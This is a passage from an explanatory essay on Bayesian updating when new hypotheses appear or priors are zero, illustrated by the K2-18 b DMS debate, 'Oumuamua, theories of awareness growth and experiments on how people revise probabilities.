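| The ten best molecules | 7% | 10% | 7% |
| All 661 molecules | 0.6% | 0.9% | 46% |

Equal shares give DMS too little prior probability, because many of the 661 molecules are industrial chemicals that nobody expects on K2-18 b. DMS was also a candidate before the mid-infrared observation, and scientists had long discussed it as a sign of life. If we gave it a tenth of the probability reserved for extra gases and divided the rest among the other 660, its posterior would be 31%. The posterior therefore depends heavily on how plausible DMS was before the observation, and there is a good case for giving propyne a larger share too.

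*Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b* (Luque, Piaulet-Ghorayeb and colleagues, 2025) analysed the near-infrared and mid-infrared data together for the first time, but this did not settle the matter. With the spectra Madhusudhan's group had published, adding DMS and DMDS to the model lowered the average likelihood slightly, giving a Bayes factor of about 0.7. With spectra Luque's team had extracted from the same observations, the Bayes factor was between 8 and 10.

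They also found that adding ethane to the models made no meaningful difference, so the data don't show whether it is there. Ethane is a common product of sunlight acting on methane. DMS and ethane both contain two methyl groups (a carbon atom with three hydrogens), joined by a sulfur atom in DMS and directly in ethane, so their two strongest absorption bands fall at about the same wavelengths.

Luque and colleagues also have doubts because the apparent mid-infrared features are so large that they would require a much hotter atmosphere than the near-infrared data and the starlight the planet receives allow. The team estimates that, if the features are real and DMS or DMDS causes them, JWST would need to observe about 25 more transits to rule out a flat line at 3 sigma. It can usually observe only three a year.

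### Where the dispute stands

Astronomers now agree that K2-18b's atmosphere contains methane. In *The Atmospheric Composition of Sub-Neptune K2-18b and Implications for its Formation*, Fernández-Rodríguez, Morello and colleagues (2025) processed the near-infrared data in 12 ways and found methane at more than 4 sigma every time. Their evidence for carbon dioxide was weaker, at about 2 sigma, and the hint of DMS disappeared in their most complete models. Newer JWST observations by another team give stronger evidence for carbon dioxide.

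What kind of planet K2-18 b is remains in dispute too. Madhusudhan's group thinks it may be a "hycean" world, with an ocean under a hydrogen atmosphere. This would explain why JWST has found no ammonia, which dissolves in water. *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (Tsai, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) models the planet's climate and chemistry together and favours a deep, gas-rich envelope, an explanation that doesn't require DMS. It proposes that the planet's slightly oval orbit takes it far enough from its star for water to condense below the layers that JWST can see. But *A Hycean Interpretation of K2-18b* (2026) argues for the ocean, and *Organosulfur Chemistry on sub-Neptunes* (2026) describes the statistical evidence for DMS as highly disputed. It says JWST has captured six passes so far, only one of them in the mid-infrared.

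Madhusudhan's group has since offered a new argument that the mid-infrared signal is more than noise. *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets* (Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues, 2026) found that the spectrum of K2-18 b resembles those of two similar planets, TOI-270 d and TOI-732 c, but not those of seven hotter or larger ones. Random noise would not make three planets' spectra look alike, and an instrument fault should affect all ten.

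This is reasonable evidence for some real absorption, though the resemblance could also come from shared data processing. The similar spectra had all gone through the same two programs, whereas the survey's mid-infrared spectra of the other seven planets had gone through different ones. But Binet and colleagues found that different programs generally give similar spectra for the same planet, which makes shared processing a less likely explanation.

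The new survey doesn't single out DMS. Ten molecules fit K2-18 b well in both of the group's versions of the data, and 19 do in all three versions that Luque's team produced. Only DMS, diethyl sulfide and chloroethane are on both lists. The choice of processing can matter more than the choice of gas. The Bayes factor for the hydrocarbon 2-butene is about 3 in one version and about 16,000 in another, although both come from the same few hours of observation. Binet and colleagues conclude that only more observations can identify the molecules, but JWST's current schedule includes no further mid-infrared observation of K2-18 b.

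A secure detection of DMS would then leave open whether something other than life made it. Chemists have produced DMS without life by shining ultraviolet light on mixtures of gases, and astronomers have found it in a comet and in interstellar space. Pica-Ciamarra and colleagues reply that the most relevant experiment produced 0.05 parts per million, at least 200 times less than they infer for K2-18 b, and needed hydrogen sulfide, which nobody has detected there. That is a good answer to the known rivals, but the solar system has no planet of this type, so chemists may well have missed some ways such a planet's atmosphere could make DMS.

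### One in a trillion

The case of 'Oumuamua depended on rival explanations that nobody had thought of. The Pan-STARRS telescope in Hawaii found the object in October 2017. It was a few hundred metres long, and its path showed that it had come from another star system. Its brightness varied so much as it tumbled that it must have been either long and thin or flat like a pancake. As it left the solar system, it accelerated slightly more than gravity could explain. Comets do this when the Sun's heat drives gas off them, but the Spitzer Space Telescope detected none of the expected carbon gases or dust.

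The Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb suggested that sunlight was pushing 'Oumuamua, since the push fell with the square of the distance from the Sun, as the pressure of sunlight does. For sunlight to push it hard enough, the object would have to be less than a millimetre thick, so Loeb proposed that it might be a light sail or other artefact built by aliens. In a 2021 book, *Extraterrestrial*, he argued for this by elimination, in the style of Sherlock Holmes: whatever explanation remains once the others are ruled out must be true, however improbable.

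Loeb estimated how unlikely an ordinary comet was to have the object's features. One object in a million would have such a shape, rotation and brightness. Perhaps one comet in a thousand would keep a steady spin while giving off gas, and one in a thousand would accelerate so smoothly. Multiplying these gives one in a trillion.

The multiplication treats the oddities as independent, which is the same flaw as in the calculation that helped convict Sally Clark. A gentle, even leak of gas could explain both the steady spin and the smooth acceleration, and the second factor of a thousand would then mostly disappear. The sail has improbable features too. An international team that reviewed the evidence in 2019 pointed out that a sail would have had to keep facing the Sun to accelerate smoothly, but 'Oumuamua was tumbling.

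Even so, the team's review did not refute Loeb, as the philosopher Christopher Cowie argues in *Arguing About Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. The team described how a natural object *could* have each of the strange properties, but left the object's shape, rotation and origin open. Loeb had denied only that a natural explanation was probable, not that it was possible. Cowie thinks the case against Loeb needs two further claims that the astronomers left unstated, one about the prior for alien artefacts and one about unconceived alternatives.

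### An unknown prior is not a fair one

In *How to Approach the Problem of 'Oumuamua*, an essay for Scientific American, Loeb says he declined to tell reporters how likely it was that the object was artificial, because gut feelings come from "prejudice", which Bayesians call the prior probability. He argues that we risk missing discoveries if we always expect the future to resemble the past. Einstein's gut feeling was that distant particles could not be linked as quantum mechanics predicts, and experiments proved him wrong.

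Loeb is right that nobody should dismiss the hypothesis before looking at the evidence, since that amounts to giving it a prior of zero. But the argument depends on a prior even if Loeb doesn't state one. The conclusion that 'Oumuamua is artificial follows from the one-in-a-trillion figure only if the prior for an alien artefact is well above one in a trillion. Loeb's reasons for taking the possibility seriously, such as the existence of our own civilization and of many planets with Earth-like conditions, are arguments about the prior.

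Cowie imagines coming home to hear church music, which his grandfather used to play. His grandfather's presence would explain the music perfectly, but his grandfather died long ago. An alien sail might likewise account for 'Oumuamua well and still be a poor explanation, unless we had a fair chance of encountering one. Cowie claims that this chance is *unknown*, because we don't know how common intelligent life is, whether it builds spacecraft, or whether it sends them to other stars.

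Eliminating rival explanations doesn't avoid the problem. If scientists list ten explanations, find serious faults in nine and accept the tenth without examining it on its own merits, the tenth may be worse than some of those they rejected. Cowie therefore considers how low a reasonable estimate of the probability of alien artefacts could be, and concludes that it could be very low. One study he cites drew random values for each unknown factor that determines the number of civilizations, within the limits scientists have proposed. It gave a 52% chance that our galaxy contains no other detectable civilization, and a 38% chance of a number so low that we are probably alone in the observable universe.

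Even if the galaxy held many civilisations, their probes might never reach us. Cowie imagines a million species like ours, each of which launched one probe like Voyager 2. A rough calculation supports his view that our chance of meeting one is very poor. If the probes are scattered evenly through a disc 100,000 light-years wide and 1,000 thick, one will come within Earth's distance of the Sun less than once in 10¹⁹ years, which is about 700 million times the age of the universe. Cowie accepts that other assumptions are far more favourable to Loeb, such as a species that builds millions of enormous craft, or one that sends probes here on purpose.

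The table shows how an unknown prior affects the conclusion. It uses Loeb's one in a trillion as the likelihood for an ordinary comet and a generous likelihood of 1 for an artefact. The last column adds natural objects of a kind astronomers have not yet described, with a prior and a likelihood of one in a thousand each.

| Prior for an alien artefact | Posterior if the only rival is an ordinary comet | Posterior if unfamiliar natural objects are also on the list |
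|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | over 99.9999% | 99.9% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99.9999% | 50% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.1% | 0.0000001% |

One might object that an unknown prior hurts both sides, since Loeb's critics can't claim that the natural explanation is better either. Cowie answers that being unable to tell how good the extraterrestrial explanation is doesn't make the two equally good. This seems right, but it supports suspending judgement more than it supports the confident rejections that Loeb complained about. The critics could strengthen their case by giving a reason to put the prior low, or by moving from the middle column of the table to the last one. Cowie would put the prior low if he had to choose, but he prefers not to rest his case on that.

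### Pan, and the blank cheque

Unconceived alternatives are more likely in some subjects than in others. Engineers know roughly what can make a bridge collapse, but physicists expect surprises at the most fundamental level. Cowie places small objects from other star systems between the two. The astronomer Karen Meech, a critic of Loeb, said that astronomers had hardly ever studied anything as small as 'Oumuamua because such objects are so faint. She gave the example of Pan, a small moon of Saturn. It looked bizarre when astronomers first saw it clearly, and no theory explained how it could have formed. Researchers later reproduced its shape in simulations.

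*Interstellar Interlopers*, an article in the American magazine Skeptic, describes several explanations that astronomers have proposed since Loeb made the argument. Alan Jackson and Steven Desch suggested that 'Oumuamua was a chip of nitrogen ice from a planet like Pluto. This would explain its flat shape, and nitrogen gas could have pushed it without the carbon gases and dust that Spitzer looked for. In 2023 Jennifer Bergner and Darryl Seligman proposed that water ice had released trapped hydrogen as it warmed. Nobody can test these ideas on 'Oumuamua, which is now out of reach. But Loeb's one in a trillion was an estimate for familiar kinds of comet, and it doesn't apply to either proposal.

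If astronomers can always say that some unknown natural process did it, no evidence could ever persuade them that something was artificial. In the essay, Loeb similarly objects to people who explained 'Oumuamua by saying that there are natural things we do not understand. Loeb says that when ordinary matter could not explain the motions of stars, scientists proposed dark matter instead of just saying that they did not understand the motions.

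Cowie concedes that this allowance for unknown natural explanations is a blank cheque "to some degree", but thinks the history of astronomy justifies it. Scientists have repeatedly found natural explanations for things that once looked like signs of life, including structures in a Martian meteorite from Allan Hills in Antarctica. He also says that the allowance should shrink as astronomers learn more about what nature can produce. On this view, surveys of ordinary comets and asteroids help the search for aliens. Finding fossil microbes on Mars might also help, by raising the prior for life elsewhere.

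An unknown natural process can also explain only so much, because a catch-all can't make every observation probable, and it gives very little probability to one that looks designed. Suppose the prior for an alien artefact is one in a billion, and a passing spacecraft photographs riveted panels on the object. If such a photograph is a million billion times as likely for an artefact as for any natural object, the odds become a million to one in favour of an artefact. An odd shape and a small unexplained push are far weaker evidence.

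Astronomers do accept that some objects are artificial. In September 2020 Pan-STARRS found an object, named 2020 SO, that sunlight was pushing without any sign of escaping gas. It turned out to be an old rocket booster from a mission to the Moon. Loeb cites the case as evidence that such a push can reveal a thin, hollow artefact. The prior also mattered, because astronomers knew that Moon missions had left rocket parts in space. A booster was therefore a likely explanation from the start, whereas astronomers have no comparable record of alien sails.

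### 3I/ATLAS

In 2025 astronomers discovered 3I/ATLAS, the third known visitor from another star system. Loeb again listed features that might point to technology. The object's path lay close to the plane of the planets' orbits, a jet pointed towards the Sun, its gas contained a lot of nickel compared with iron, and it accelerated strongly for its apparent size. It also came from roughly the same direction as the "Wow!" signal, an unexplained burst of radio waves from 1977.

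This time the ordinary explanation was much stronger, because 3I/ATLAS had a visible cloud of gas and dust from the start. Skeptic gives natural explanations for most of the listed oddities. Jets can come from several active patches on a rotating comet, carbon dioxide ice can supply the push, and nickel is easier to detect in a comet's gas than iron, which tends to stay in the dust. In late 2025, after several spacecraft had photographed the object, NASA's associate administrator Amit Kshatriya said that all the evidence pointed to a comet.

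A list of coincidences is also weaker evidence than it looks if someone chose them after seeing the object. If a comet has 50 features that a person might check, and each has a 5% chance of looking unusual, then five or more will look unusual about one time in ten.

Finding more interstellar objects would help to settle what 'Oumuamua was. In the essay, Loeb expected the Large Synoptic Survey Telescope in Chile, now called the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, to find many objects like it. If flat, icy fragments are common between the stars, some of them should pass close enough for astronomers to identify the gas they give off. Astronomers would then know that such natural objects exist and could estimate their prior by counting them.

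## What should happen to the probabilities when a new hypothesis is thought of?

Suppose a scientist is weighing explanations A and B and a catch-all, as in the earlier example, when a colleague suggests a new explanation, C. The scientist cannot use Bayes' theorem here, because the suggestion is not evidence and C had no prior of its own. The scientist needs another rule for giving C a probability and adjusting the others.

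### Taking the new hypothesis out of the catch-all

The obvious place to take C's prior from is the catch-all, because "something else" included C. Earman called this "shaving off" a new theory. Suppose the scientist had guessed that the data had a likelihood of 0.01 under the catch-all, which made A 75% probable. The data have a likelihood of 0.5 under C. Out of the catch-all's prior of 0.1, the scientist moves 0.04 to C and leaves 0.06 in the catch-all, keeping its likelihood at 0.01.

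| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Posterior before C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 34% | 75% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 8% | 19% |
| C | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 56% | – |
| Something else | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 2% | 6% |

A has lost more than half its probability without any new data. It is still four times as probable as B, because the priors and likelihoods of both explanations are unchanged.

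The old guess for the catch-all's likelihood now looks far too low. The catch-all contained C all along, so its likelihood was the average of 0.5 for C and 0.01 for the rest, weighted by their priors. That average is 0.206, about twenty times the guess. A scientist who had known this would have put A at 34% from the start. The likelihood guessed for the remaining 0.06 may also be too low. If someone now proposes D, with a prior of 0.02 and a likelihood of 0.5, A will fall again, to 26%.

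The result also depends on C's prior of 0.04, which the scientist had to choose after seeing the data that C explains so well. The prior should be the probability C would have deserved if someone had thought of it before the data came in. With a prior of 0.004 instead, C would end up at 11% and A at 67%.

### Old evidence and new theories

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, turn this procedure into a general rule that doesn't need a guess about the catch-all. Their example is a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each with a strip that detects salmonella. She thinks each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. The likelihood of this is one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and one in 3,125 for a careless one. If she thought a careful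 and a careless kitchen equally probable beforehand, she should now be almost certain that the kitchen is careless.

But five infected dishes out of five would be surprising even in a careless kitchen. The inspector wonders whether the strips themselves were contaminated, in which case every test would be positive and the results would have a likelihood of 1. If she gives all three hypotheses equal priors, contaminated strips are now 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Such an unusual fault should have a lower prior, but even with a prior of one in a thousand, contamination would be about six times as probable as a careless kitchen.

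The inspector has run no new test, so the support for the new hypothesis must come from the five old results. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayesians have trouble explaining how old evidence can do this. Once someone has learned the evidence, its probability is 1, and conditioning on it again changes nothing. Yet scientists often count old evidence in favour of new theories. The long-known oddity in Mercury's orbit, for example, strongly supported general relativity.

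The philosopher Daniel Garber suggested that scientists in such cases learn a new fact, that the theory implies the old evidence. Wenmackers and Romeijn are sympathetic to this approach, but object that it starts with the theory already among the hypotheses. They propose going back to the time before the evidence came in, giving the new hypothesis a prior, and then conditioning on the old evidence as if for the first time. The inspector also has to redescribe that evidence, because she had recorded that five dishes were infected when she knew only that five strips were positive.

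### Open-minded Bayesianism

In their theory, open-minded Bayesianism, Wenmackers and Romeijn represent a hypothesis using probability functions, each of which gives a probability to every possible set of data. "Each dish has a 20% chance of infection" is a single probability function, and a vaguer hypothesis is a set of them. The catch-all is the set of all probability functions that no current hypothesis includes. Nobody assigns weights to the members of this set, so its likelihood has no definite value. Its prior is above zero but also has no definite value.

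They consider two ways to calculate with such a catch-all. The "vocal" way uses τ for the catch-all's prior and *x* for its likelihood, and keeps both symbols in every formula. It multiplies the priors of the listed hypotheses by 1 − τ so that all the priors sum to 1. When someone proposes C, the scientist splits τ into a definite prior for C and a smaller unknown remainder. This answers Bartlett's charge of inconsistency, because C's prior was always part of τ. But every posterior then contains the unknown symbols, and only ratios, such as A's posterior to B's, have numerical values.

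The "silent" way leaves out the catch-all and makes every probability conditional on the truth being on the list. A starts at 80% given that the truth is A or B, and falls to about 34% given that it is A, B or C. The formulas are much simpler, but the scientist may give C any posterior and scale the others down to fit, so the old evidence need not affect the choice.

Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore recommend combining the silent and vocal approaches. The inspector uses the silent approach while she has only the two hypotheses about the kitchen. When she thinks of the possibility that the strips are contaminated, she switches to the vocal approach, chooses a prior for that hypothesis as if she had considered it from the start, and recalculates. She then returns to the silent approach with three hypotheses.

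The inspector learns how probable it is that the strips were contaminated, but only on the assumption that one of her three hypotheses is true. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limitation. Their theory in effect takes Lindley's reply to Barnard, that posteriors are conditional on there being nothing new, and adds a rule for changing that condition. It is less help to an inspector who has to decide whether to close the restaurant, because she also needs some view of how likely it is that she has missed another hypothesis.

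### Keeping the old ratios

A was four times as probable as B before and after the discovery of C. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that this should always happen. Their rule, *reverse Bayesianism*, says that for any two events E and F that a person could already describe:

new P(E) / new P(F) = old P(E) / old P(F)

*A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* (Romanovskiy 2022) gives an example of awareness growth. Someone choosing between Surinamese, Indonesian and Italian food for dinner has forgotten about the Mexican restaurant near home. Suppose the probabilities of choosing each were 50%, 30% and 20%. If the person remembers the Mexican restaurant and gives it 20%, the rule reduces the others to 40%, 24% and 16%. This is an *expansion*, because the new possibility lies outside the old ones. In a *refinement*, the person notices that an old possibility has parts,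 for example that there are two Italian restaurants in town. These share the original 20% for Italian food, and the other probabilities stay the same.

The rule gives a surprising answer if "something else" counts as an old event. Discovering C then only divides up the catch-all, which had a posterior of 6%, so A must stay at 75% and C can have at most 6%, however well it explains the data. The rule works much better when the scientist applies it to the priors instead of the posteriors. A, B and the catch-all keep their priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, C gets 0.04 of the catch-all's 0.1, and the scientist then conditions on the data again.

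People often become aware of a possibility and learn something about it at the same time. Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, gives the example of a patient who knows that he has one of three diseases, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor tells him that researchers have found two variants of the third disease, and that his tests rule out one of them. The patient can't condition on this news in the usual way, because he had never given the excluded variant a probability.

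Piermont's rule, *extended Bayesianism*, has two steps:

1. Extend the old probabilities to the new, finer list without changing any of them. The patient might divide the third disease's 1/4 equally between its variants, 1/8 each.
2. Condition on the news as usual. Removing the excluded variant leaves 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which become 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

The patient could have divided the 1/4 differently, so the rule doesn't fix the answer exactly. The probability of the first disease could be anywhere from 1/2, if the excluded variant had almost none of the 1/4, to 2/3, if it had almost all of it. But the first disease must remain twice as probable as the second, because the news ruled out no part of either. Piermont proves that the rule is equivalent to a condition on bets. Someone who preferred betting on one event to betting on another may reverse this preference only if the news has ruled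 out part of the preferred event.

The rule requires very little when the news concerns something entirely unfamiliar. Suppose the doctor tells the patient that he carries a gene he has never heard of. He has no view about how it relates to any of the three diseases, so each disease could occur both in people with the gene and in people without it. The rule then allows almost any new probabilities, as long as a disease that had probability zero before still does. Piermont compares such news to a paradigm shift. This seems right, since the patient's old opinions are no guide to what the gene means, but he still needs some other guidance to choose his new probabilities.

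### Should the old ratios ever change?

The philosopher Anna Mahtani gives an example in which the ratios can't all stay the same. You are about to see the toss of a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You therefore give heads, tails and the lion 50% each. Then you discover that some ten-pence coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. Heads and tails should stay at 50% each, so the lion must lose some of its probability to Stonehenge. But reverse Bayesianism also requires the lion to stay as probable as heads.

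A defender of the rule can reply that "tails" and "the lion" were a single event for you until you heard about Stonehenge, so you must decide which of them keeps the old 50%. Tails should, because you based the 50% on the coin's symmetry, not on the picture. This saves the rule, but it requires a judgement about what the old probability was based on.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson give a case in which the ratio between the probabilities of two quite different hypotheses should change. You see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Someone then points out that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. This should lower the probability that they are having an affair relative to the probability that they are merely close friends.

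For example, suppose that before the visit you gave an affair a probability of 5%, close friendship 45% and mere acquaintance 50%. You thought such a secret visit had a likelihood of 0.5 if they were having an affair, 0.005 if they were close friends and 0.001 if they were acquaintances. The visit then raised the probability of an affair to 90% and lowered that of close friendship to 8%. Once you think of the party, you might raise the visit's likelihood under close friendship to 0.1. The probability of an affair is then 35% and that of close friendship 64%, so the odds between them have gone from 11 to 1 in favour of an affair to nearly 2 to 1 against it.

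Thinking of the party changed your view of how probable the visit was if they were close friends, but it did not change the ratio of the priors, 5% to 45%. So, as with A, B and C, you should keep the old ratios among the priors and then go through the evidence again. This also works for Piermont's case of a card player who thinks an opponent is irrational because the opponent's moves make no sense under the rules. When the player discovers that the game has two variants, the moves become more probable for a rational opponent, and irrationality becomes less probable.

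Another of Steele and Stefánsson's cases shows how much old evidence this reply may have to cover. You are wondering whether the film at your local cinema is a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to you that films differ in how difficult their language is. You think the cinema's owner likes simple films and that thrillers tend to have simpler language, so a thriller now seems more probable. You can say that your knowledge of the owner was old evidence whose relevance you had missed. But any prior a real person holds already reflects a lifetime of evidence like this. The ratios are sure to stay fixed only for someone who could list all that evidence and go through it again, which nobody can do.

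Romanovskiy accepts that reverse Bayesianism has exceptions but doesn't think it should be abandoned. Its appeal is that it changes the probabilities only as much as the new possibility requires, just as conditioning changes them only as much as new evidence requires. He proposes using it as one part of a general procedure for revising probabilities. In practice, this suggests keeping the old ratios by default and departing from them when the new idea changes how probable a known fact is under one of the old hypotheses.

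How you become aware of a hypothesis can also be evidence. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness*, study a buyer who hires a contractor without being aware of all the contractor's possible cost levels. Every contractor whose costs are higher than the buyer has imagined wants to mention such costs, since the buyer's offer would otherwise be too low to accept. When there are only three possible cost levels and the buyer hasn't thought of the highest, contractors at the two lower levels also gain by mentioning it, because it makes them look cheaper. But if the buyer has overlooked only *lower* costs, no contractor will mention them. So the buyer has to consider who had a reason to speak up, and Francetich and Schipper keep the old probability ratios only among the cost levels that this reasoning doesn't rule out.

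### Can new hypotheses keep someone from the truth?

By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, a Bayesian who gives the true hypothesis a positive prior from the start can be certain that her forecasts will approach the true probabilities. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, ask whether this still holds if she adds hypotheses along the way. It does if the additions eventually stop, because she then has a fixed list that contains the truth, and the theorem applies.

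If new hypotheses keep arriving forever, her forecasts can keep going wrong even though the truth is already on her list. Suppose a coin is fair and she is almost sure of it. After 20 tosses, someone proposes a hypothesis that made exactly those 20 results certain and now gives heads an 80% chance on the next toss. The fair-coin hypothesis gave that sequence a probability of about one in a million. Even if the new hypothesis gets a prior of only one in 10,000, it is now about a hundred times as probable as the fair-coin hypothesis, and her forecast for heads on the next toss jumps to about 80%. The new hypothesis will soon predict badly, but by then someone can propose another that fits all the tosses so far.

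The catch-all's limited prior need not prevent this, even though each new hypothesis leaves less of it for the next. Earman worried that later theories would get priors too small to give them a chance, but Sterkenburg and de Heide find that later hypotheses can still have too much influence. Suppose each newcomer gets half the prior of the previous one. One more toss of a fair coin makes up for this by halving the true hypothesis's likelihood. If the first gap is long enough and each later gap between newcomers is one toss longer than the last, every newcomer can distort the forecasts as badly as the first.

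Sterkenburg and de Heide propose that old evidence should not count in favour of new hypotheses. The reasoner sets a new hypothesis's likelihood on the past data equal to the product of the probabilities she gave each observation when she forecast it. The hypothesis's posterior when it is introduced then equals its prior, and it can gain probability only by predicting later observations better than its rivals. If the total prior available for new hypotheses is limited, she can again be sure that once someone proposes the true hypothesis, her forecasts for the next observation will approach the true probabilities. Sterkenburg and de Heide leave open whether her probabilities for the whole future will also approach the true ones.

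This seems too strict for the food inspector. The hypothesis that her strips are contaminated would enter with only its prior, even though it obviously explains five positive tests out of five, and she would have to do more tests to learn anything. Her case differs from the coin's in where the prior should come from. Before testing, she could have thought of contaminated strips and said roughly how common they are. Before the 20 tosses, there were about a million equally good hypotheses of the form "exactly this sequence will occur". If they had shared a modest prior, each would have had far too little to overtake the fair coin. The failure arises when someone sees the data, picks the sequence that fits and gives it a prior much larger than its share. But few scientific hypotheses have either a known base rate, as contaminated strips do, or an obvious set of a million rivals, as each sequence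 does. For the rest, predicting new results is a much safer test than fitting old ones.

### Telling unawareness from certainty

A question can give someone who has never thought of a hypothesis a reason to revise their probabilities, even if it gives no such reason to someone who is certain that the hypothesis is false. Suppose someone with no special knowledge asks two drivers whose cars won't start, "Could it be the immobiliser?" One driver has already considered the immobiliser and is certain that it works, so the question gives this driver no reason to change anything. The other has never thought of it and should now add it to the possible explanations, which makes the others slightly less probable.

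Piermont distinguishes giving a hypothesis zero probability from never having thought of it by looking at the opposite hypothesis. A driver who gives zero probability to the immobiliser being faulty gives probability 1 to it working, but a driver who has never thought of immobilisers assigns no probability, not even zero, to either claim.

Philosophers often use betting odds to measure probabilities, but odds can't reveal the second driver's state of mind, because offering a bet on the immobiliser would make the driver aware of it. Some cases also involve both an overlooked possibility and a doubtful belief about it. The diner who overlooked the Mexican restaurant had once believed, without checking, that it went bankrupt. A reminder brings back both the restaurant and that belief, and a telephone call would show whether the belief was true.

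### When something with probability zero happens

Bayes' rule is undefined when something with probability zero happens, as it did to the driver who was certain of a flat battery and then saw bright headlights. Economists have proposed rules for such moments. One by Pietro Ortoleva, the *hypothesis testing model*, also applies to evidence that was merely very improbable. According to Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, a person has several possible sets of priors, a probability for each set (a "prior over priors") and a threshold. She works as follows:

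1. She starts by using the most probable set of priors, as if it were the only one.
2. If it gave a new piece of evidence a probability above the threshold, she conditions as usual.
3. If not, she rejects it. She uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of all the sets, switches to the one that is now the most probable, and conditions that one on the evidence.

In an earlier draft, Ortoleva describes an investor who uses an economic model to forecast the market when a financial crisis strikes. Suppose she gave 90% probability to a calm model, in which a crisis has a 0.1% chance, and 10% to a turbulent model, in which it has a 10% chance. Her threshold is 1%, and the crisis was less likely than that under the calm model, so she reconsiders both models. Multiplying each model's initial probability by the chance of a crisis under it yields 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 for the calm model and 0.1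 × 0.1 = 0.01 for the turbulent one. The turbulent model is now about 92% probable, so she switches to it. If the crisis had had zero probability under the calm model, she could not have used Bayes' rule within that model, but she could still have switched.

The evidence must have a positive probability under at least one of her models. An ordinary Bayesian with the same two models would have averaged their forecasts from the start, and so would never have had a zero probability to overcome. Ortoleva's investor has a simpler task because she needs only one model at a time, but a small difference in the threshold can change which model she uses. With a threshold of 0.05%, she would have kept the calm model after the crisis, although the turbulent one was eleven times as probable.

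Ortoleva restricts how an agent's beliefs can change. Suppose that on learning X she would be sure of Y, on learning Y she would be sure of Z, and on learning Z she would be sure of X. Ortoleva's central axiom, Dynamic Coherence, requires that she then have the same beliefs after learning X as after learning Z.

Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Inertial Updating*, start instead from the idea that when people learn something, they adopt the probabilities closest to their old ones among those that fit the new information. The result depends on the measure of closeness. Suppose a driver gives 60% to a flat battery, 30% to an empty tank and 10% to a broken starter motor, and then learns for certain that the battery is fine. Some measures lead to the Bayesian answer, 75% for the tank and 25% for the motor. Ordinary geometric distance divides the battery's 60% equally between the other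 two, which gives 60% for the tank and 40% for the motor.

A distance exists even where Bayes' formula breaks down, so this rule always gives an answer. If the driver had been certain of a flat battery and then ruled it out, geometric distance would give the tank and the motor 50% each. Another distance measure gives the same result as Bayes' rule wherever that rule works, and otherwise uses a second, backup set of probabilities. A driver whose backup favoured the tank over the motor by 3 to 1 would then give the tank 75%. Dominiak and colleagues prove that inertial updating and Ortoleva's model permit exactly the same patterns of choices, although inertial updating changes beliefs as little as possible and Ortoleva's model involves rejecting a theory.

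These rules are of limited help to the psychologist who gives telepathy a prior of zero. She assigns a positive probability to a run of 17 correct cards, because luck or fraud could produce it. If her threshold is zero, or if she uses backup probabilities only when Bayes' formula is undefined, she will condition in the usual way and her probability for telepathy will stay at zero forever. She needs a threshold high enough for the run to make her reconsider, and an alternative set of priors that gives telepathy a probability above zero.

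A threshold like this will often raise false alarms, because any particular long sequence of tosses is improbable even if the coin is fair. These alarms are mostly harmless, since someone who reconsiders all her sets of priors after an ordinary mix of heads and tails will normally choose the fair coin again. But she can choose only among the sets she already has. The investor can switch to the turbulent model because she had thought of it before the crisis. If neither model includes the true cause of the crisis, she will have to think of that cause before she can consider a model that includes it.

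## How do people handle zero priors and unlisted alternatives?

Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero, but people who call something impossible can change their minds within minutes. People also tend to revise the probability of one explanation without adjusting the others, and to neglect causes that are missing from a list. Psychologists have studied these habits using crime stories, college courses and cars that won't start.

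### An eleven-year-old suspect

Basieva and colleagues gave 57 students in California a story in which a woman named Jane finds her jewellery missing. The students divided 100 percentage points among nine people, including a burglar, a cleaner, a gardener and Jane's 11-year-old son Chad, and a tenth entry for "other persons". Three quarters gave Chad exactly zero, and the average for him was 1.5%. About half of the students then learned that Chad had secretly crashed a car and needed money for the repairs, which the jewellery would cover. Their average for Chad rose to 34%. In a second experiment, with 58 students, the new information was that Jane's husband John had gambling debts, and the average for John rose from 1.6% to 39%. About 20% of the students who updated went from zero or nearly zero to more than 50% in one step.

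The remaining students judged how probable the claim about Chad's crash was, and judged it again after learning that Chad was the thief. Their averages were 40% and 79%. Bayes' rule requires the two kinds of change to be in proportion:

P(thief given crash) / P(thief) = P(crash given thief) / P(crash)

The averages make the right-hand side about 2, so Chad's 1.5% should have become about 3%. The left-hand side is about 23.

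This comparison depends on the 40%, which looks far too high. Very few 11-year-olds crash cars, and the students gave this figure only after reading a detailed account of the crash. If they would have given a probability of 3.5% before anyone suggested a crash, the two sides would match.

Basieva and colleagues say that a student who typed 0 probably meant some small number, since the study allowed long decimals but did not encourage them. They still think that Bayesian updating can't explain the results, and they doubt that people's beliefs are so finely graded. But the number need not be very small. Suppose the student meant 0.2%. If one in twenty children who steal their mother's jewellery does it to pay for a crashed car, and one in 10,000 innocent children has such a debt, the Bayes factor is 500. Learning of the debt then raises the student's probability that the child is the thief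 to 50%.

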